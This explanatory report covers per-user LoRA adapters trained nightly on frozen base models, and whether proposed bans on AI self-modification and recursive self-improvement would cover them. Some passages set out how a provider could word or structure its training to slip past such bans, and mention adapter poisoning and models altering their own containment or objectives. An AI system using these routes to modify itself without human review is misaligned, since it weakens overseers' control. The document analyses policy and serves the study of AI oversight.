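# Per-User Adapters on Frozen Base Weights under Bans on AI Self-Modification

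## How a per-user adapter works

A per-user adapter is a small set of trained numbers that a provider adds to a large AI model to fit it to one user or customer. The large model's own numbers, called its base weights, don't change, and all users share them. Engineers developed the technique to save memory and money, but some proposals would now forbid AI systems to modify themselves after release. If such a ban refers to changes to a model's weights, it is unclear whether it covers an adapter trained after release on one customer's emails. The wording might fail to cover the adapter (a loophole), or legislators might exempt it on purpose (a safe harbor). Both possibilities depend largely on what an adapter is and how providers make and use it.

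### Weights, training and the low-rank correction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. It multiplies these vectors by large tables of numbers called weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every possible next token. To set the weights, a training program runs a passage through the model, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, works out which small change to each weight would have raised that probability (the gradient), and makes the change. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a smaller, more specialized body of text, starting from weights that are already trained, and full fine-tuning can change all of them.

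This gets expensive for anyone who wants many versions of one model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and fills about 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fully fine-tuned versions fill about 35 terabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$, so that later training never touches it, and learn a correction of a restricted form. Where the original layer turns an input vector $x$ into $W_0x$, the adapted layer computes

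$$y = W_0x + BAx$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 4096 columns, so it reduces the 4096 entries of the input $x$ to the 8 numbers in $Ax$. The rank is the number of entries in $Ax$. $B$ has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and it expands those 8 numbers into a vector of 4096 entries, which the layer adds to the ordinary output $W_0x$. With a rank of 1, $A$ is a single row $a$, $B$ is a single column $b$, and the correction is $b(a \cdot x)$. The product $a \cdot x$ measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, and the layer adds $b$ to its output in proportion to the match. A rank-8 adapter has eight such pairs of $a$ and $b$ for each matrix it corrects.

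The full matrix has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values in an adapter as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. With the paper's example of rank 8 and dimensions around 4096, that makes 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 trained values, or 0.39% of the number in the full matrix.

Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the product $BA$ is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base. They also multiply the correction by a constant, which works much like the learning rate. The gradient still has to travel back through the frozen matrices to reach $A$ and $B$, so training an adapter this way requires access to the base weights. LoRA saves memory because a standard optimizer keeps two running averages for every number it trains, and LoRA trains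 only the adapter. On GPT-3, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and raised the speed of each graphics processor from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens a second.

A real adapter has one of these pairs for each matrix the engineers choose to correct. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Their adapter for GPT-3 used a rank of 4 on two of the four attention matrices per layer and took up 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the model's size. On the tasks they tried, LoRA roughly matched full fine-tuning.

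LoRA has several relatives, all of them small trained or computed additions to a model that otherwise stays fixed:

- Adapter layers, an older design, are small extra layers that sit between the existing ones. They slow the model down: GPT-2 medium took 21 to 30% longer over a single short input.
- Soft prompts and prefixes are trained vectors that go in front of the user's text, where they use up part of the length the model can read.
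- Bias-only training adjusts the constants that a layer adds after multiplying, about 0.1 million of the 125 million parameters in the small model RoBERTa-base.
- A steering vector is a fixed vector that the operator adds to the model's internal state at some layer, often computed from contrasting examples without any gradient training.

### Separate and merged adapters

Since $W_0x + BAx$ equals $(W_0 + BA)x$, an operator can deploy the same adapter in two ways. The operator can keep $A$ and $B$ in their own file and do the small extra multiplication each time, or add $BA$ to a copy of the base matrix once and store the sum, which gives a merged adapter. The outputs are the same apart from rounding. The merged version runs as fast as the original model, which Hu and colleagues count among LoRA's main advantages over adapter layers.

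Separate and merged adapters look very different on disk. $BA$ is a full 4096 by 4096 table, even though it is computed from only 65,536 numbers, and merging it will normally shift nearly all of the 16.8 million weights a little. Someone with only the merged file has no general way to tell which part of a weight came from the base. With the adapter as well, they can subtract $BA$ to recover $W_0$, and Hu and colleagues propose switching tasks by subtracting one product and adding another. The recovery is exact in theory, but with the 16-bit numbers that models usually run on, each addition or subtraction can leave a rounding error, so a careful operator would keep a clean copy of the base. An operator can also merge one adapter, train another on top and merge that too, so the changes accumulate.

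Merging works well for one customer with a dedicated machine but poorly for a service with many users, because each merged model is as large as the base. Such a service keeps the adapters separate and holds one copy of the base weights in GPU memory. For each request, the server loads the user's adapter from storage if it is not already in memory, then runs the model with that adapter attached. The next request may come from another user and use a different adapter. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes when stored this way, compared with 35 terabytes for separate full copies.

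Merged models make batching difficult. Graphics processors are efficient only when they handle many requests at once, and a merged model can apply only one user's correction to the whole batch. With separate adapters, the server can compute $W_0x$ for everyone together, which is nearly all of the work, and then add each user's own small $BAx$. Hu and colleagues suggested this in 2021 for settings where speed is not critical. Throughout, the base weights never change, and if the operator deletes a user's adapter, that user returns to the plain shared model.

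### The training loop for one user

A per-user adapter is trained on a record of one person's requests and good answers to them. The record could include drafts the user accepted, corrections they typed, or other things they have written. Training can start on a schedule, after a set number of new interactions, or when a person starts it. It adjusts $A$ and $B$ so that the adapted model gives more probability to the recorded answers. A sensible operator tests the new adapter on examples held back from training before replacing the old one.

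In the simplest arrangement, the provider trains the adapter once on a fixed history and then freezes it, like the base. With continual updating, the provider trains it again as new data arrives, usually starting from the adapter that the last run produced. The difference matters for any rule about self-modification, because a continually updated adapter inherits whatever the earlier runs put into it, including any mistakes.

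Kim and Kim (2026) built and tested a continual loop in *SPRInG*. The frozen base model is Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with about four billion parameters. Each user gets a rank-8 LoRA adapter on two of the attention matrices in each layer. The data are real histories of abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 Amazon customers. Kim and Kim sorted each user's texts by date and split them into five periods. They trained the initial adapter on the first period. After each later period, they updated the adapter, starting from its previous values, and tested it on the latest tenth of that period's texts.

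The system does not train on everything that comes in. It gives each new text a drift score, which compares the probability $p_{\text{base}}$ that the plain base model assigns to the text with the probability $p_{\text{adap}}$ under the current adapter (both as averages per token, on a logarithmic scale):

$$S = -\log\frac{p_{\text{adap}}}{p_{\text{base}}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}$$

Kim and Kim set $\alpha$ to 1, which simplifies the score to $2\log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{adap}}$. Suppose the base model gives a review a log-probability of −2.0 per token and the adapted model gives it −2.6. The score is −1.4. If the adapted model instead predicts the same review better than the base does, at −1.5, the score drops to −2.5. Gibberish that is improbable under both models, say at −6.0 and −6.5, scores −5.5. The highest scores therefore go to well-formed texts that the current adapter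 predicts badly, which Kim and Kim take as a sign that the user has changed. The adapter trains on the highest-scoring 30%.

Some texts remain hard to predict after the update. The system keeps up to 50 of these per user in a buffer, as plain text. When the user asks for something new, the system searches the buffer for relevant items, runs the adapted model once with them and once without, and averages the two sets of probabilities. When nothing in the buffer is relevant enough, it uses the adapter alone.

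Careless continual updating can make an adapter worse than no adapter. Kim and Kim measured word overlap with what the user really wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they updated an adapter on all of the incoming abstracts, its overlap fell from 0.319 to 0.282 over four periods, ending below the unadapted base model's 0.298. On reviews, the same method slipped only from 0.310 to 0.306 and stayed just above the base. When they selected texts by drift score, the adapter alone averaged 0.324 on abstracts, against 0.301 for the base. It is less clear how much of this gain came from the drift score itself. A random 30% of the texts gave 0.312 on abstracts, about half of the improvement over training on everything, and on reviews random selection and the drift score were almost equal, at 0.312 and 0.313. Adding the buffer raised the average on abstracts to about 0.350, so more of the total gain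 there came from stored text than from the adapter.

In this design, and in larger systems that adopt it, the model's own probabilities, with and without the adapter, determine which examples it learns from next, and no person picks them. The targets in the experiment were texts written by people, but a commercial assistant would probably learn in part from its own earlier answers, at least those that the user accepted. Kim and Kim warn that somebody could poison the stream of preferences, or that an adapter could drift toward harmful aims, and they recommend that users be able to reset it.

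### What companies were building in 2026

A reset is easy only if somebody has kept track of which adapter is which. This is trivial with one user but takes a lot of software with millions. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) describes MinT, a system that does this. (PEFT, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the general name for LoRA and similar methods.) MinT gives each adapter an identity and numbered revisions, and records the training that produced each revision, the evaluations, and where the adapter is loaded for serving. An operator can therefore name an adapter, test it, put it into service, roll it back to an earlier state or retire it. Mind Lab also ran LoRA training on a trillion-parameter base model, so the method is not limited to small models like Kim and Kim's.

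Mind Lab's plan clearly centers on adapters. One strong shared model would support millions of persistent personal adapters, each carrying one person's preferences, skills and habits with tools. Facts and documents would mostly stay outside the adapters, in searchable storage. This is a research program with infrastructure behind it, but serving millions of users is still a goal.

Engram, a startup that trains models on the knowledge of particular organizations, is closer to the market. It launched publicly in June with $98 million and early partnerships with Microsoft, the workspace company Notion and the legal AI company Harvey, Quartz (2026) reported. In its launch announcement, carried by VCAonline, Engram promised a continuously improving memory unique to each customer. Co-founder Jessy Lin said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning* that Engram trains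 a model per team and does "a lot of adapter fine-tuning". Her co-founder Dan Biderman said yes when asked whether a Notion agent would have an adapter that keeps learning as the workspace grows.

Engram uses adapters, but Lin did not say which kind is in the product, only that the company's tools include LoRAs, prefixes and sparse architectures. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* lists a method called Cartridges among Engram's technical foundations. Cartridges trains a compact attention cache for a collection of documents. An attention cache is the store of intermediate numbers that a model normally builds up while it reads, so a trained one is similar to a prefix and does not change any weight matrix. The same profile describes the Microsoft 365 work as still a pilot.

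Biderman argues for training mostly because it saves tokens. He says a trained model can use 100 tokens to answer a question about a company's people or priorities that would take the best general models 100,000. This is a founder's example, not a benchmark, but it explains why a business might want its knowledge in trained weights even when a search tool could look it up. He also told Sequoia Capital that Engram needs direct access to the weights, which is easiest with open models. Engram would have to partner with companies whose models are closed. It began with teams because they have more orderly records, and Biderman expects it to reach individuals' phones and computers in time. In the long term, he envisions hundreds of millions of personalized models.

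First Person Labs has a similar aim. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein contrasts the seven-month-old company with ChatGPT, which remembers details about its users, and Claude Code, which takes notes on their preferences. The founders think models can become more personal than that. It is unclear whether they train an adapter for each user, so the company is evidence of demand but cannot serve as an example of the technique.

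### A running example: ten million adapters

None of these systems is known to run at the scale that would make the problem acute for a regulator, so the example here is hypothetical. An assistant has ten million users and a base model of 70 billion parameters, whose weights never change. Each user has a separately stored rank-8 adapter, which the provider retrains every night on that day's conversations, starting from the previous night's version. Software selects the training data, as in SPRInG, and starts the runs.

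Suppose the model has 80 layers with vectors of 8192 entries, and the adapter corrects two square attention matrices in each layer. (Real models often have a narrower second matrix, so this slightly overestimates the adapter's size.) Each correction takes 8 × (8192 + 8192) = 131,072 numbers, so all 160 take about 21 million, or 0.03% of the number in the base. At two bytes per number, one user's adapter takes up 42 megabytes.

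| | One user | Ten million users |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter parameters | 21 million | 210 trillion |
| Storage for separate adapters | 42 megabytes | 420 terabytes |
| Storage for merged full copies | 140 gigabytes | 1.4 million terabytes |
| Training runs per year | 365 | 3.65 billion |

The last storage row shows why no provider would merge adapters into the base at this scale. More surprisingly, the first row shows that although each adapter is tiny compared with the base, together they hold 3,000 times as many trained numbers.

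By a common rule of thumb, LoRA training takes about 4 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per base parameter for each token, compared with about 6 for full fine-tuning. If each user's nightly run covers 10,000 tokens once, it takes 4 × 70 billion × 10,000, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. All ten million runs together take 2.8 × 10²² FLOP a night and roughly 10²⁵ a year, but this training is spread over separate adapters that are never merged into a single model.

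A human reviewer who spent one minute on each new adapter would need about 83 working years to review one night's output, so software has to do nearly all of any checking the provider does.

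## What proposed bans on self-modification actually prohibit

A ban on self-modification can apply when a model's weights change, when a system gains a certain capability, when an AI does AI research, or when training uses more than a set amount of compute. Proposed bans often combine several of these triggers. Their key provisions don't mention adapters, so applying them to the ten million nightly updates of the assistant in this example takes some interpretation.

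### Four triggers and one adapter

A rule about weights is the easiest to enforce. An inspector can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and compare it with last month's. In the running example, the base file always matches, but the adapter files change every night. The provider therefore passes if the rule covers only the base file and fails if it also covers the adapters.

Under a capability-based ban, somebody has to test the adapted model against a limit and retest it whenever the adapter changes. Most personal adapters would probably pass, since learning how someone signs off emails doesn't bring a model closer to any serious danger. The ban covers a forbidden capability whether it comes from new weights, an adapter, a prompt or a search tool, so keeping the base frozen gives the provider no advantage.

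A ban on AI doing AI research is harder to interpret. Software chooses the training texts and starts the runs, which produce a model that suits its user better, but it repeats one recipe that human engineers wrote and never looks for a better one. People who worry about recursive self-improvement usually mean a loop in which an AI designs a more capable AI, which then designs the next one. An adapter trained every night on a machine-learning engineer's code and experiment notes comes closer to that loop, even though its file is the same size as every other user's, 42 megabytes.

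A compute limit depends only on the number of operations. One user's nightly run takes 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the limits in recent proposals are 36 million to 3.6 billion times that amount. Such a limit can cover these adapters only if regulators add many runs together or if the base model already exceeds it.

### Red lines around self-improvement

One early wording appears in the IDAIS-Beijing statement, which came from a March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, held by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems with similar or greater abilities. The statement is a nonbinding declaration of principle, and this wording does not mention weights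 or fine-tuning.

The scientists' proposed ban covers what a system is able to do, so an assistant that could start its own training would violate it even before doing so. The scientists wanted human assistance as well as approval. A user who ticks a box to allow nightly personalization has arguably approved it but hasn't assisted with it. The provider's engineers assisted by building the pipeline, but they may have done so months before most of the training runs, and it is unclear whether that would be enough.

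"Improve" is also ambiguous. In Kim and Kim's experiment, adapters trained on selected abstracts brought the model's output closer, on average, to what each researcher wrote. This improved the model for that researcher, but there is no reason to think it made the model more capable in general. Read literally, the red line covers this kind of improvement, but if it is meant to prevent runaway gains in general ability, most personal adapters should be allowed.

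ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, published a stricter rule later in 2024. Its plan *A Narrow Path*, which aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, includes the condition "No AIs improving AIs". Those words contain no exception for human approval.

Read literally, this condition makes compliance depend on how the training data is chosen. SPRInG uses the model's own probabilities to pick the texts it trains on, so one could fairly say that an AI is improving an AI. If the provider picked texts at random instead, ordinary training software would handle the whole update and the argument would be much weaker. Random selection did about as well as SPRInG's drift score on product reviews, so the provider could switch to it there with almost no loss in performance, claim to comply, and keep updating ten million adapters every night.

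### A treaty based on compute

A draft international agreement from November 2025 avoids many of these questions by limiting the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent artificial superintelligence until the world can develop it safely, while people keep access to current, safe applications. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is further training after a model's main training run. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. No government has adopted the draft, and its drafters concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

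The lower limit presumably exists because further training can add a lot of capability with a fraction of the original compute. Adapter training is a form of post-training, so this limit applies to the assistant. One user's nightly run uses about one 36-millionth of it. All ten million runs in a single night use just over a quarter of the limit, and the cumulative total passes it on the fourth night. The provider would want inspectors to count each run separately, and it has a decent argument, because the adapters are never combined in one model. But the small size of each run is not reassuring if the provider can later combine what was learned across many runs.

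The draft also prohibits dangerous research, which covers work that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This prohibition could matter more for adapters than the FLOP limits do. If a laboratory found a way to get large capability gains from tiny adapter runs, every run would stay far below the limit, and inspectors watching for large clusters of chips would have little to find. The research prohibition would probably apply to work on such a method, even if nobody ever exceeded a limit. The drafters warn that new development methods could make their agreement less effective.

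### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced a U.S. bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They introduced it on September 23, and the Senate version is S. 5493. It has not become law, and the Associated Press reported that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill is still relevant to adapters because it combines capability, AI-research and compute triggers, and one provision directly concerns self-modification.

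Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities at or above human level across a broad range of tasks. The summary doesn't mention weights, fine-tuning or adapters, and the closest term it uses is "modified".

Under this wording, a base model is already over the limit if an easily trained adapter could take it there, even if nobody has trained that adapter yet and the base weights stay frozen. The summary gives no test for "easily", but a nightly run that produces a 42-megabyte file must be among the easiest modifications. This probably changes nothing for the assistant in the example, since training on someone's email is unlikely to give a 70-billion-parameter model broadly superhuman abilities. It would matter a great deal to a company whose base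 model is just short of the limit.

The bill's list of "precursor" traits is much broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the listed traits, including inside a company. One of these traits is a system's capacity to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

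An adapter clearly changes how the assistant functions, but whether the assistant has the capacity to make that change itself depends on how the provider built it. If the model can call a training tool when the user tells it to learn something, it fairly clearly has that capacity. If a timer starts every training run and the model has no access to the training software, the provider can argue that its pipeline modifies the model from outside. The capacity for self-modification doesn't seem to require training, since an assistant that rewrites its own stored instructions may well be modifying its functions even if its weights and adapters don't change.

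The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. Reason, a libertarian magazine that is critical of the bill, argues that this first trait already covers leading models, since the sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". That seems to be the correct reading of the text. If so, the provider of a sufficiently strong assistant would have broken the law by possessing the base model, whatever the status of its adapters.

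*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, reports that the bill's pause on advanced AI would apply to systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. No single adapter could push a smaller model over the compute threshold. If the base model already exceeds the threshold, it is unclear whether nightly personalization counts as work on an advanced system, which the pause would stop, or as ordinary use of a finished one.

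A provider that exploited gaps in this wording would be taking a risk. Sanders and Casar would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to Reason, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. A company that moved forbidden training into adapters to escape the ban would risk punishment for circumvention. A company with no such plan could still be found reckless if it knew that its adapters might acquire a banned trait and released ten million a night without adequate tests.

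### Narrower bans and a monitoring bill

Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act in late September. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would prohibit recursively self-improving models and any model that independently alters its containment, shutdown controls or core objectives. The prohibition would hold until federal safeguards are in place and an agency has approved the activity. When Stan reported this, Khanna had shared a summary and planned to introduce the bill, but Stan had not seen its text. The reported provisions don't mention weights, fine-tuning or adapters.

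The software that shuts a model down normally runs outside the model, where an adapter cannot change it. It is harder to tell whether an adapter has changed a model's core objectives. No file in a language model contains its objectives, so an inspector would have to infer them from the model's behavior. An adapter trained on the answers a user accepted could shift that behavior a little each night. The provider would argue that the model didn't make this change on its own, because the provider's pipeline made it.

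Khanna's requirement of agency approval could help ordinary providers, because the agency might approve nightly personalization as a type of activity, with conditions, instead of reviewing each case. It is less clear whether small companies, such as a startup that trains adapters on someone else's open model, would be involved at all, because the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

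Casar has also called for a narrower bill than the one he introduced with Sanders. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in early November, and in a podcast interview released on November 11 he proposed a "skinny bill" to do so, which he thought might attract Republican support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed back to the broader bill, Reason reported. The key term therefore remains undefined, and providers have no text to apply. If a future bill adopts the usual meaning, AI that iteratively designs and builds better AI, an adapter that learns one person's tone would fall outside it. The machine-learning engineer's adapter would be a closer case, particularly if the engineer used the adapted model to design its successor.

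The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (Whitesides, 2026) would require monitoring but would not ban anything. The unnumbered draft, dated August 20, 2026, covers the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, evaluates frontier models before release. The institute's director could sign such an agreement only if the developer agrees to disclose, on request, how much of the research and development behind the model was done by AI. The disclosure could include an estimate of how much of that AI work happened "without human review" and how the estimate was made. The evaluation would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research autonomously.

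In the running example, the estimate would look bad for the provider, since close to 100% of the nightly updates happen without human review. But the provider might never have to give it, because the evaluation takes place before deployment and the adapters come afterward. The adapters would count only if the director treated an updated assistant as a new frontier system, and the draft does not mention weights, fine-tuning or adapters. Still, the draft would give the government some information about automated development, which a simple prohibition does not do by itself.

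### What a clause about weights would look like

These proposals mostly lack a rule triggered by changes to a model's weights. The closest provision covers systems that modify their own functions, but it is broader and vaguer. A rule about weights would still appeal to anyone who wants a ban that courts can apply. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that defining a ban by the final catastrophe is useless because the law has to act before the harm. It adds that vague definitions tend to lead to fines after the event and that companies learn to work around them. It recommends crisp thresholds for an AI ban, since nuclear treaties did better by banning concrete precursors.

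A change to a weight is about as crisp as a precursor can be. The following clause is an illustration, and no legislator has proposed it:

> After deployment, no parameter of the system may be changed by a process the system runs or triggers without human approval.

The provider's lawyers would dispute nearly every phrase of this wording, though it appears at first to cover the ten million adapters. The assistant is in use, the adapter weights change every night, software starts the process, and nobody looks at the results.

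- **"After deployment".** The provider could call each night's adapter a new product, which it trains before that product's own deployment the next morning.
- **"Parameter of the system".** If the system is the base model alone, no parameter has changed. This depends on whether an adapter is part of the model.
- **"Changed".** The provider could train a new adapter from scratch each night and delete the old one, so that it replaces a file and never changes a number in it.
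- **"Runs or triggers".** A clock starts the runs at two in the morning. The assistant has triggered them only if the clock and the training software belong to the system.
- **"Without human approval".** An engineer approved the whole schedule last spring, and every user accepted the terms of service.

The last phrase is also grammatically ambiguous. If it describes the change, a person has to approve each new set of numbers. With ten million updates a night, that would end the service or make approval a formality. If it describes the triggering, a person only has to have approved the schedule, which would permit almost everything.

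Not all of these arguments would succeed, and a judge would probably reject the one about replacing files. But the provider needs only one to succeed, and the argument about the base model is reasonable. The clause is attractive because its wording is precise, but the provider can tell from the same wording to put the training in a separate file.

Even the strictest reading does not cover text in a database, because that text is not a parameter. A weight-based ban would stop the nightly training but still allow the buffer of stored texts, which helped slightly more than the adapter did in Kim and Kim's experiment on abstracts.

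### A loophole or a safe harbor

If a court accepts that "the system" means only the base model, the adapters are legal because of a loophole. The drafters wanted to stop unsupervised changes after release, the adapters are unsupervised changes after release, and the wording happens to miss them. Legislators could instead define the system as everything that runs when the user sends a request, and then add an exemption. Again as an illustration:

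> This rule does not apply to an adapter that the provider stores apart from the base weights, loads for one user only, and has tested as the regulator requires.

One user's well-tested adapter is legal either way. The two versions part company over other things the same provider might do.

| What the provider does, with no human approval | "System" means the base model only | "System" means everything that runs | Everything that runs, with the exemption |
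|---|---|---|---|
| Updates one user's adapter and tests it as required | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Updates one user's adapter with no tests | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Trains one adapter on everyone's data and loads it for all users | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Merges an adapter into the copy of the base that it serves | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lets the assistant rewrite its own stored notes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

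The shared adapter in the third row is the most worrying case for the base-only wording. It changes the assistant for ten million people at once, just as an update to the base weights would, but the wording doesn't cover it because the adapter's weights are in a separate file. If the provider merges the same adapter into the weights it serves, the change becomes visible and probably illegal, although the outputs stay the same apart from rounding. With the exemption, the shared adapter is no longer protected because it serves more than one user.

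Relying on a loophole is also risky for a provider. The provider owes the regulator no tests or records, but a court may read the clause according to its purpose, or the legislature may amend it. Under an anti-circumvention provision like the one Sanders and Casar propose, designing a system to fit the loophole could itself be evidence of intent to evade the ban. A safe harbor demands more of the provider, which must meet its conditions and be able to prove it. In return, the provider knows in advance that the adapters are legal, and the regulator knows where they are.

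## Whether a swappable adapter is a change to the model

A provider that wants its nightly adapters to escape a ban on weight changes will say that an adapter in its own file is not part of the model. The simplest argument against this starts from the arithmetic:

1. Since $W_0x + BAx = (W_0 + BA)x$, a model computes the same function with an adapter separate or merged in, apart from rounding.
2. A rule about modifying models should treat two models alike if they compute the same function.
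3. Merging an adapter changes the model's weights, so it is a modification.

If all of this is right, attaching a separate adapter is also a modification. Merging clearly changes weights, so the argument depends on the arithmetic and the principle of equal treatment, and both need some qualification.

### How equal the two versions are

The equation holds in exact arithmetic, but models usually store each weight in 16 bits or fewer, so merging rounds each weight to the nearest value the format can hold. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of a small adapter survives this rounding. They trained the adapter to correct small missteps that Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, makes in long coding tasks. In the usual 16-bit format, the adapter's median change to a weight was 1.5% of a rounding step, and only 2.6% of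 the weights changed after merging. Merging lost about two thirds of the update's overall size, and what remained had a cosine similarity of about 0.26 to the trained update (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). In NVIDIA's compressed release of the same model, which stores most of the affected weights in 8 or 4 bits, merging lost 93% of the update's size, and the 4-bit weights didn't change at all.

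This update was tiny by design, and merging preserves larger adapters better. *BYOD* (2026) describes a rank-1024 adapter that makes an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fill in many words in parallel. The adapted model averaged 48.7% on nine benchmarks with the adapter separate and 48.3% after merging. The largest gap on any benchmark was three questions out of 125. A small numerical difference can still be visible. In an example from *Sol-H3* (2026), which is about speeding up a video model, merging an adapter changed a dinosaur's appearance, a girl's hairstyle and the timing of a burst of butterflies.

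Merging can therefore lose much of an adapter's update to rounding, but this doesn't help a provider that wants to exempt separate adapters. The Nemotron adapter applies its whole update when kept separate and about a third of it when merged. If the merged copy counts as modified, it would be odd to exempt the separate version, which departs further from the base. A rule about stored numbers can even get the two cases backwards. An inspector who compared the 4-bit weights before and after merging would find no difference, although the same adapter, kept separate, would still alter what those layers compute.

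The provider can also make the equation nearly exact by storing the merged weights in 32 bits, which doubles the memory they need but makes the rounding steps 65,536 times finer. Rounding matters more for testing. Sandha and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter on the same data, without allowing for rounding, and it lost most of its benchmark gains when they merged it. A regulator should therefore not accept a test of the separate adapter as evidence about a merged release, or vice versa.

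### Removable, auditable and confined to one user

The principle of equal treatment is easier to attack. A provider can point out that a separate adapter is removable, since deleting one 42-megabyte file returns the user to the base model. It is also auditable, since an inspector can see exactly which numbers the provider added, and it affects one person, while a change to the shared weights affects ten million. These are sensible distinctions for a law to make. Building codes commonly allow a tenant to put up a low movable partition without the permit that a brick wall needs, even if both divide the room in the same way.

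But a change to all of a model's weights can have these properties too. Hu and colleagues write a fully fine-tuned model as $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Phi_0$ is the original weights and $\Delta\Phi$ is the total change to them. A provider could retrain all 70 billion weights of the example assistant, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and save $\Delta\Phi$ as its own file, leaving the base file and its hash unchanged. The server could add the difference when one customer connects and remove it afterward, so this change would also be removable, open to inspection and confined to one customer.

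A file storing the change to every weight would be as large as the base, 140 gigabytes, which rules out keeping one for each of ten million people. Files for a hundred corporate customers would total 14 terabytes, which is affordable. If a company retrained every weight in a model and kept the difference in a separate file, hardly anyone would call the model unmodified.

Removability depends mostly on the provider's record-keeping, since any change can be undone if somebody has saved the original. Confinement depends on a server setting, and the provider could load one user's adapter for everybody without further training. An adapter's small size helps somewhat with auditing, because a small file is easier to store, compare and test than a large one, but an inspector cannot tell what the adapter does by reading its 21 million numbers.

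The principle therefore needs to be narrower. If two models compute the same function, both should count as modifications of the base or neither should, but one may be allowed and the other prohibited. Removability, testing and confinement are good reasons for a safe harbor to permit a change, but they don't show that there was no change.

### Prompts change the function too

The provider's better reply is that this argument counts far too many things as modifications. If we treat the assistant as a function from a user's message to the probabilities of possible replies, that function changes when the operator adds "answer briefly" to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). It also changes when the assistant saves a note that the user is vegetarian. If every change to the function counted as a modification, a ban on unapproved self-modification would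 forbid the assistant to save that note.

In the files on disk, a prompt is an input, while an adapter is part of the machinery that processes inputs. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that this distinction is less clear inside a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models.

In each layer, attention produces a vector for the current token. A feedforward network, which handles each token separately, then multiplies that vector by a weight matrix $W$ and processes the result. Let $a$ be the vector that attention produces without some piece of context, and $a_C$ the vector it produces with that context. In the simplest version of the layer, the context can affect the feedforward network only by turning $a$ into $a_C$. To get the same result without the context, one needs a change to the weights such that $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa_C$. The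 smallest one is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

This is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Take a two-dimensional example:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a_C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

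With the context, the layer computes $Wa_C = (3, 3)$. The patched weights give the same output without the context, since $(W + \Delta W)a = (3, 3)$.

The patch works only for this token. Suppose that for another token, attention produces $(0, 1)$ without the context and $(1, 1)$ with it. The right answer is again $(3, 3)$, but the patched matrix gives $(1, 3)$, so the second token needs its own patch. An adapter, by contrast, is one fixed change applied to every token.

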